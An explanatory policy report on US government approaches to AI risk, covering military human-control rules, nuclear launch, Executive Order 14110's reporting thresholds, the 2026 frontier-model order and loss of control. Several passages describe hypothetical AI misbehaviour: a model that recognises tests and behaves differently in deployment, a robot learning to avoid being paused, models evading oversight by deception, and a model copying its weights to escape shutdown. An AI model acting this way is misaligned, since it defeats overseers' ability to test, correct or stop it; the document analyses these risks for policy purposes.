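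Critics can worry that discussion of extinction distracts from present harms and still accept that extinction is possible. Senior officials have limited time, and work on hypothetical systems leaves them less of it for problems such as a faulty benefits program. Companies may also prefer to discuss future models, because rules about those cost them less today than rules about products they already sell.

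Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised a public statement on extinction risk that May, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. A later experiment gives this some support. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more. The experiment does not settle what happens inside a government, because an agency's staff and budget are limited in a way that worry is not.

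The same tests and offices can arguably serve both fairness and safety. The National Science and Technology Council argued in 2016 that the two are related technical problems, because in both, developers try to prevent unintended behaviour and gather evidence that failures are unlikely. NIST's framework covered both. Biden's order defined red-teaming as a search for flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

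A shared method may still be used more for some risks than for others. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Until NIST issued guidance, the reports had to include results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself, according to the text in Stanford HAI's tracker. The list did not include discrimination. Some remedies also work for one kind of harm but not another. For example, a right of appeal helps a tenant whom software has wrongly rejected, but it can't stop a model from copying itself.

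In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris acknowledged that AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons on a scale that could endanger humanity. She also applied the word "existential" to harms that were already happening. If an elderly man is thrown off his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

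Harris wanted governments to address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, and in line with this aim, her announcements that day included the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, and the draft of what became M-24-10. Politically, the speech made it harder to dismiss either group of risks, but its broad use of "existential" was less useful as a definition. An existential catastrophe usually means a permanent one, and the man who lost his healthcare can still win an appeal. Calling both his case and an engineered pandemic existential doesn't help an official divide a fixed budget between them. The official needs to know how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

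## Human control of weapons and nuclear launch

Harris also announced in London that about 30 other countries supported a declaration on military AI. By then American defence officials had been writing about human control for more than ten years. They mostly meant that a person should decide when to use force, and they worried that people would hand too much of that decision to a machine. This differs from loss of control, in which a machine acts against people's intentions and they cannot correct it, even if they meant to hand over very little.

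### Three cases

Suppose an army sends out a drone that finds and destroys an enemy tank without human approval. Its designers built it to do this, the commander knew it would, and the operator could have recalled it at any time. The army has delegated the decision to kill while keeping control of the drone. People who object to this drone want a rule about what armies may delegate.

A second drone attacks only targets that its operator has picked. Halfway through a mission she orders it home, but its receiver is faulty and it flies on. Strictly speaking, she has lost control of it, because for a few minutes it acts against her intentions and she cannot stop it, even though nobody delegated too much to it. But this is close to an ordinary accident, because the drone does nothing to hide the fault or to prevent engineers from repairing it.

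In the third case, a company tests a language model that has no connection to any weapon. The model recognises tests and behaves well during them, but behaves differently once customers use it. Requiring a person to approve every strike would not prevent this, and testing helps much less than it does with the drone. If the drone's receiver fails on one flight in 100, engineers who make 300 independent test flights have about a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.99^300). But no number of tests will reveal the model's misbehaviour if it recognises every test.

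The two dangers can also combine. If an officer must approve each strike but relies on a deceptive model to identify the target, her approval protects people less than it appears to.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, deals with the two drones. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it and later analysed the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

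The directive's central rule requires designers to leave a weapon's commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The first drone fits this definition, and the directive does not ban it. Two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces could use it. Weapons exempt from this review included those that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks and do not target people.

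The department did not define "appropriate". The right amount of judgement depends on the weapon, which is a good reason to leave it open. If ten missiles will hit a ship in 20 seconds, an officer who has to approve every defensive shot has two seconds for each. But a commander can hardly break a rule that does not set an amount. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase in its revised directive without clarifying it.

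Under the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not choose new targets on its own if it loses contact with its operator. The weapon may still attack a target the operator chose earlier, so the rule would not necessarily help an operator who wants to call the aircraft back.

The phrase "loss of control of the system" appears ten times in the 2012 text, which does not define it. Three of those uses add "to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy or a hacker takes over the weapon. The other seven do not, so they could also cover a weapon that nobody controls. The text's definition of a failure lists causes such as coding errors, jamming and unexpected situations on the battlefield, but not a system that pursues goals of its own.

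The Department of Defense dropped the phrase from the revision of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that took effect in January 2023. The revision refers instead to "failures" and to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This may have been only an editorial change, since an official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Some of the new requirements would help people keep control. For example, before the armed forces use an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

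Neither version of the directive covers the deceptive model in the third case. The directive has never applied to autonomous systems for cyber operations, and the 2023 text explicitly excludes systems that are not weapons.

The National Science and Technology Council had described the directive in its October 2016 report, in a chapter on international relations and security. Some governments at United Nations talks had asked whether people exercised "meaningful human control" over decisions about life and death. The council correctly called this "an undefined term", but the American phrase was also undefined. The report's pages on weapons do not mention the problems described in its passage on safety and control, such as the cleaning robot that covers up a mess.

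The council also recommended that officials finish a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. They had not done so by 2023, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. The paper pointed out that the directive did not cover the CIA, although the agency had used armed drones abroad.

### "Governable" AI

Defence officials came closer to discussing loss of control when they turned from weapons to AI in general. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, proposed five principles for all military AI, from logistics software to weapons. The board's *AI Principles* were advice and did not state the department's position. The fifth principle was that AI should be "governable", meaning that it can detect and avoid unintended harm, and that people can switch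 it off if it misbehaves.

Board members argued over who should shut off deployed AI systems that behaved in unintended ways. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, an earlier draft required only that AI systems be able to "disengage or deactivate" such systems. Some members thought this left too much to chance, and the board changed the text to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

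The Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020, but its version again requires only "the ability to disengage or deactivate" systems and does not specify who would do it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said "there has to be a way" to do so, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Neither his statement nor the adopted wording rules out a fully automatic off switch.

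In the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, members considered whether the department should be required to have a way to disable every AI system completely. They worried that this would hold AI to a higher standard than existing weapons, some of which operators cannot recall after a certain point. But they also wrote that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", by which they meant more than an equipment failure such as a broken receiver.

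The board also recommended designs that allow "safe interruptibility". For example, a supply robot that learns by earning points for deliveries may learn to avoid soldiers because it loses time whenever one pauses it. The board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning systems can learn the best behaviour for their task despite such interruptions. The 2016 research plan had not covered this subject in its passage on long-term safety, but the board included it in its advice to the Defense Department three years later.

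The board also cited a talk from the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, an article by DeepMind's safety team, and the research plan's chapter on safe and secure AI. It recommended that the department fund university research on AI safety, security and robustness. This is the clearest documentary link between military ethics and research on loss of control.

### Nuclear weapons

*AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reported that arms control experts had urged the National Security Commission on AI to insist on human control of nuclear decisions. The Biden administration committed to such control in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

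The word "informing" in the 2022 wording means that a human must be involved in preparing the information the president receives, as well as in the launch itself. Without that requirement, software could mistake a flock of birds for incoming missiles and send the warning straight to the president, who would then decide on false information. A person checking the warning first might still miss the mistake, particularly with only minutes to check.

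In February 2023 the State Department put a similar sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version that November did not include it. More than 50 countries, not including China, had endorsed the final version by the end of 2024. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, governments should train the people who use military AI and test systems for their intended uses. They should also be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by "disengaging or deactivating" a system, which is nearly the wording of the Pentagon's fifth principle.

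The US government's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons became firmer in October 2024, when a framework accompanying Biden's national security memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using these weapons. A month later, in Lima, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as an agreement on preventing AI from controlling such decisions. The Lima statement expressed shared intent but included no means of checking compliance, and it did not mention the information that reaches a leader before the decision.

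Both countries had already signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the declaration acknowledged possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control of AI. Within about a year, the two governments had addressed both loss of control of AI and human control of nuclear launch, but in separate texts. The Lima statement limits what leaders may delegate to AI, but it does not address a model that breaks into a military network without anyone's permission.

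### Did the military vocabulary carry over?

These texts have few links to the later official language on loss of control, and most of those links concern switching systems off. Trump's December 2020 order on AI in civilian agencies mentions the Defense Department's principles by name. Its instruction on deactivating misbehaving systems, which NIST later repeated, probably comes from the fifth principle, which it closely resembles. If so, military advisers who had read AI safety research helped shape what became the standard civilian wording.

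That wording covers only cases where people notice the misbehaviour and the switch works. Biden's October 2023 order refers to models that evade human control through deception, while neither the directive nor the five principles mention deception by the system itself. The timing also counts against the directive having directly influenced the order, because the Pentagon dropped the words "loss of control" from the directive nine months before Biden signed the order.

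It is also unclear whether the same people wrote both kinds of text. Schmidt chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the congressional commission on AI, but neither body drafted the 2023 order. Officials who worked on weapons policy may have commented on it without leaving a public record. The published evidence suggests that the older vocabulary made it normal to require an off switch for AI, while the fear that a system might get around the switch came mainly from elsewhere.

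### Human control in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who had the right to limit what the military delegates to AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted during contract negotiations that the department not use its model Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules, and declared the company a "supply chain risk".

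According to Klare, Trump issued two more cautious directives on AI in June of that year partly because advanced models had shown "rogue behavior", getting around limits set by their programmers.

Trump and Xi then discussed AI directly. After Xi visited the United States in September, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The list did not mention human control of weapons.

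That subject came up when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much narrower limit than "any military decisions".

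Either version covers more than the nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had discussed, but the commitment is less definite. Bessent described it in an interview with CNBC, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every target, or only that a person orders the operation to begin. Under the second reading, the drone that chooses which tank to attack would comply, because a commander sent it.

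The incident channel may be more useful against loss of control. If an American AI model escaped human control and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that the US government had not ordered the attack. The September announcement did not define an "incident", so the two governments still had to decide whether they would report such an attack.

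## Dangerous capabilities in private models: the executive order of October 2023

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy covered weapons that the government bought and used. In 2023 officials turned to models that private companies were building for the public. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on their largest models, in some cases before training had begun.

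### From uses to models

Before the October 2023 order, federal policy had mostly dealt with AI one use at a time. Medical regulators looked at AI that reads scans, and transport regulators at self-driving cars. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered many kinds of automated decisions, but it too started from a system's effects on people.

This approach works badly for general-purpose models. The same language model can summarise a lease, write a computer program and explain how a toxin affects the body, and no single regulator deals with all three. Rules about use also do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, so someone willing to do it will ignore another rule about how chatbots may be used. Developers are easier to regulate because they can be identified, have reputations to protect and usually want to obey the law.

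*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a central dispute in frontier AI policy. Supporters of use-based rules argue that they let developers experiment without licences and many technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third approach, which is to regulate large developers as companies. Biden's order combined all three approaches. It defined a kind of model, imposed a reporting duty on companies, and addressed particular uses in many of its other sections.

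### What the order contained

The White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has eight guiding principles. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own use of AI, and lead other countries towards common safeguards.

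Most of the work on dangerous capabilities was in Section 4. Its main tasks, with due dates counted from the day Biden signed, included the following (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

| Task | Lead department | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on the largest models and computing clusters | Commerce | 28 January 2024 |
| Propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Commerce | 28 January 2024 |
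| Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Defense | 27 February 2024 |
| Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | OSTP | 27 April 2024 |
| Issue guidelines for red-teaming | Commerce, through NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| Plan and develop tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and other hazards | Energy | 26 July 2024 |

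The order required the Energy Department's tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of existing capabilities, meaning models somewhat better than any that companies had built. The legal basis for the proposal on cloud companies was a national emergency declared over foreign cyberattacks. The proposal would also have shown officials which foreign customers were renting American chips that export controls might have stopped them from buying.

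### The definition, element by element

The order's term for the models it was most concerned about is "dual-use foundation model". A model has to meet all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data. A language model that learned from much of the web qualifies, while a program that has only ever processed chest X-rays does not.
- It "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label the data first.
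- It has at least "tens of billions" of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The order does not give an exact minimum.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs highly at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Only the last condition concerns danger. It covers abilities that a model could "easily" be modified to have, as well as those it already has, because developers and customers can give a finished model new skills by retraining it on a small amount of data. The order did not define "easily."

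The order then gives three examples of serious risk, two about misuse and one about models that evade human control. Because "such as" introduces them, a model could also qualify by being dangerous in some other way.

The weapons example is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. This compares what people could do with and without the model, and it is hard to apply. Suppose one in 10,000 untrained people who tried to make a certain weapon would succeed using books and the internet, and five in 10,000 would succeed with a model's help. The model has made success five times as likely, yet almost everyone still fails. A reader could call that change substantial or trivial, and the answer should probably depend on how many people try and how many the weapon could kill. The wording also leaves out trained scientists, who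 might use a model to make something worse than they could make alone. Officials would have had to cover that case under the general phrase about serious risks.

The cyberattack example has no such limit to non-experts. It refers to "powerful offensive cyber operations" through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, against a wide range of targets. A model that finds one flaw in one old program would not fit this description. Finding flaws is also valuable for defence, since a company has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Biden's order told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software. The government therefore had reason to learn which models had this skill without forbidding it.

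A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using its dangerous abilities. This is sensible because a customer may find a way around the safeguards, and a thief who copies the model can remove them.

### What companies had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Under the order, developers of potential dual-use foundation models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and their red-teaming results. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

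Until NIST issued its guidance, the reporting section required companies to hand over the results of "any" red-teaming they had done on subjects such as biological weapons. It did not require them to run any particular test, so a company that had never tested in these areas had no results to hand over. The section also did not let the department stop a release. If a report had described an alarming model, officials would have had to persuade the developer to hold it back or find some other legal power.

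The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email the department every quarter with its plans for the next six months. On 15 April, for instance, it would list any training run above the threshold that it planned to start by 15 October. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, a small burden for businesses of this size.

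In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that the reporting duty stretched the Defense Production Act too far. Mehra reads the law as a tool for securing the supply of goods the country needs for its defence, not for demanding disclosures about what AI might do one day. Mehra makes the same complaint about Trump's use of the law to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020 and Biden's use of it during a shortage of baby formula.

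The Commerce Department replied that defence manufacturers were starting to build AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know which models would be available, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. It said the government also needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to make weapons. The law expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base, which makes the argument strong for questions about supply and reliability. The argument is weaker for the results of tests on biological weapons, which show little about whether the armed forces can get the software they need. The legal basis also led the department to present a reporting duty that came from worry about dangerous models largely as a survey of military suppliers.

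### The thresholds in practice

Officials could not tell which models met the definition without testing them, and they wanted reports before a model existed to test. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting, and set three compute thresholds to apply until it did:

- 10^26 operations to train a model of any kind
- 10^23 operations for a model that learns mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA
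- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data centre

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter: roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters to improve.

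Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models that any company released openly in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is 38 percent of the order's reporting threshold, so Meta would not have had to report this training run. The model is well above the threshold of 10^25 that the European Union's AI Act uses for its stricter duties. The Commerce Department acknowledged in September 2024 that the American threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

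The result depends on how one counts operations. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together, and counting each pair as one operation would give only 1.9 × 10^25 for Llama. The department's proposed rule closed this loophole by counting each pair as two operations.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run slower because they spend much of their time moving data. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run would take about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time, does about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly used for training, so the cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them.

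The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. The same cluster could reach it in under 17 minutes, and a group with only 100 H100s could do so in 11.6 days, so it applied to many more organisations, possibly including university laboratories. But it fitted the definition poorly, because a model trained almost entirely on DNA has hardly learned from broad data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order's interim rule required reports on "any model" above a threshold, so the threshold mattered more than the definition to a company deciding whether it had to report.

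### Is compute a good measure of danger?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it, neither of which is true of a model's skill at chemistry. But the paper also calls compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only as a first filter.

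Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks, regardless of what it cost to train. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would be impractical. The thresholds spared nearly all developers from having their models assessed. Without them, somebody would have to assess every model, including those of small start-ups, and only the biggest companies could easily afford it.

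A second complaint is that efficiency keeps improving, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, made this point in the *Recommendations* section of its July 2024 report on open models. It cited Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition, while Llama 2 70B has enough.

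The example is strong evidence against the definition's minimum size, but weaker evidence against using compute as a measure. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on 2 trillion, so by the formula they took 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations respectively. These nearly equal amounts of compute describe how the models compare much better than the ninefold difference in size does.

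Over a longer period, more efficient training does undermine a compute threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Biden's order dealt with this by telling the Commerce Department to update the reporting conditions regularly. But the department would have had reason to raise the threshold as cheaper chips brought more companies above it, and reason to lower it as better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

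Developers may also get capable systems without one enormous training run. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points to methods that combine the answers of several models, and to training spread over computers in different places. Spreading out the training could have avoided the order's cluster threshold, which covered only machines in one data centre. The Commerce Department dropped the single-data-centre condition from its proposed rule, but it also raised the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Combining models is harder to deal with, since each may be well below the threshold for training compute. Extra compute used after training, when the model works on a question for longer before answering, is also harder to deal with.

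Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, an AI developer's primer on the weaknesses of compute thresholds, acknowledges that compute is easy to verify and to apply to different systems. The strongest argument for the order's thresholds was that they triggered only a duty to report. Flagging a harmless model wastes a few hundred hours on paperwork. If the order had banned models above 10^26 operations, the same mistake would have done far more harm. Missing a dangerous small model is the more serious error, and the order had no good remedy for it outside biology.

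### What agencies concluded about misuse

Three documents from 2024 show what officials made of misuse once they had studied it, and none of them restricted a model.

The Homeland Security Department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished its evaluation of AI and CBRN weapons in April and published it in June. The office warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). It was most worried about chemical and biological weapons. A would-be attacker with good instructions still needs a laboratory, but Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes "cloud labs" as a possible way around this, since customers can order experiments remotely, perhaps under a false name.

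In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors". Her description is broader than the order's concern with non-experts, and it applies equally to honest researchers. Partly for this reason, the office recommended controls on particular data and services more than limits on AI in general. For example, it wanted closer oversight of cloud labs and criteria for keeping data on what makes a pathogen dangerous out of public databases that models could learn from.

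It also wanted standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Callahan told the outlet that the leading developers wanted to do a good job on CBRN risks but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The government could plausibly fill this gap, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret and companies cannot get it by hiring. But the recommendations were not enforceable, and the office noted that the country had no overall legal framework for overseeing AI research.

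The measure on synthetic DNA had more force. Biologists order custom DNA from companies that make it. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the White House's OSTP on 29 April 2024, recommended that these companies check both what customers order and who they are. If an order matches a "sequence of concern", the company should verify that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, companies were to look for the best match with germs and toxins that the government already regulates.

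This approach works whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none, because officials watch for the materials and do not have to know which models are dangerous. However, a list of known dangers may miss something new, and AI tools for biology are useful because they can design new sequences.

Under the framework, agencies that fund research were to require their grant holders to buy DNA only from companies that followed it. The framework did not bind the companies directly, but a large customer can change a market this way, and OSTP expected other funders to do the same. Buyers without federal money, who would probably include any terrorist, could still go to a company that does no screening. In September 2024 OSTP gave federally funded researchers until April 2025 to comply. In May 2025 Trump ordered a revision, and *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*,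 a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, states that agencies will revise or replace the framework.

The NTIA studied the hardest case, models whose developers publish the weights (another word for parameters). Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Researchers and small companies benefit because they can examine and adapt the model without asking permission.

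In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. The government needed to learn how much risk open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. The agency argued that a ban in 2024 would have made this evidence harder to gather.

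The NTIA's recommendation to wait depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Officials who need eight months to write a rule can act before the weights are public if open models are a year behind, but not if the gap shrinks to six months. The NTIA therefore wanted the government to test closed models as an early warning. But it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them well, so waiting was reasonable only if somebody built that capacity in the meantime.

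### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, through an order that cancelled many of Biden's directives. The revocation ended the duty to report under Executive Order 14110, four months after the Commerce Department had proposed its permanent rule.

Training compute may still matter in American law without the order. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts and regulators might treat compute as a sign of a system's risk, even under existing law that sets no threshold. For example, a judge deciding whether a developer had been careless might expect more testing of a model trained with 10^26 operations than of one trained with a thousandth of that.

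### The "covered frontier model" of 2026

The executive branch returned to the idea of monitoring the most capable models about 16 months after the revocation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires agencies to develop secret benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies.

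Developers of such models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers can use the model. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

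CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework's details in August but did not publish them. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that they were still secret in mid-October. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework describes a covered model as closed-source and state-of-the-art, with national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It leaves out open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to add them.

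| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Published in the order | Rests on classified benchmarks |
| Dangers | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health; CBRN weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control as examples | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Size | At least tens of billions of parameters; reports due above 10^26 operations | Not public |
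| Who decides | Commerce sets technical conditions for reporting | Director of the NSA |
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access for the government |
| Open models | Included | Excluded, according to Axios |

The 2026 order is better targeted in one respect, because it bases review on what a model can do, as critics of compute thresholds had wanted, and lets officials examine the model itself instead of reading the developer's account of it. Keeping the benchmarks secret is also defensible, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid the review.

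But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsiders to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, which would keep the benchmarks secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that much of the industry does not know which models the framework covers. A developer can ask the government whether its own model is covered, but outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike.

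Whether the scheme is voluntary is also debatable. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that a company that has seen this happen to a competitor is not really free to refuse. The think tank is critical of Trump but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified. If it is right about the pressure on companies, the government had more control over releases in the summer of 2026 under Trump's order, which disclaims any such control, than Biden's order ever gave it.

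The 2026 order covers a much narrower range of dangers than the 2023 order. It does not mention chemical or biological weapons, although the AI Action Plan of 2025 had already called for tests of those risks, and it has no counterpart to the 2023 clause on models that evade human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

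The nearest wording is in a memorandum that Trump signed three days later, which requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That requirement does not help officials identify dangerous models outside the government. The cyber benchmarks might still identify some models that could escape human control, because a model needs to be good at hacking to break out of its developer's computers. But they would miss a model that stays on those computers and misleads the people who check its work.

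## Loss of control enters official definitions

One of the three examples of a serious risk in Executive Order 14110 was a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Federal research planners had written about similar problems since 2016, but the order put the concern into a legal definition. Three months before the order, companies had included a related worry, about models that copy themselves, in promises they made to the White House.

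### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Biden said people had to be "clear eyed and vigilant" about the threats from new technologies, as WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) reports. He was announcing eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September.

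The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to red-team new models, with significant attention to five subjects, including the capacity of models to "make copies of themselves". To do this, a model would have to reach the file that holds its weights, find or rent another computer, copy the file there and run it. The size of the file is not much of an obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in about 27 minutes. Once a second copy is running somewhere the developer does not know about, switching off the first does not stop the model.

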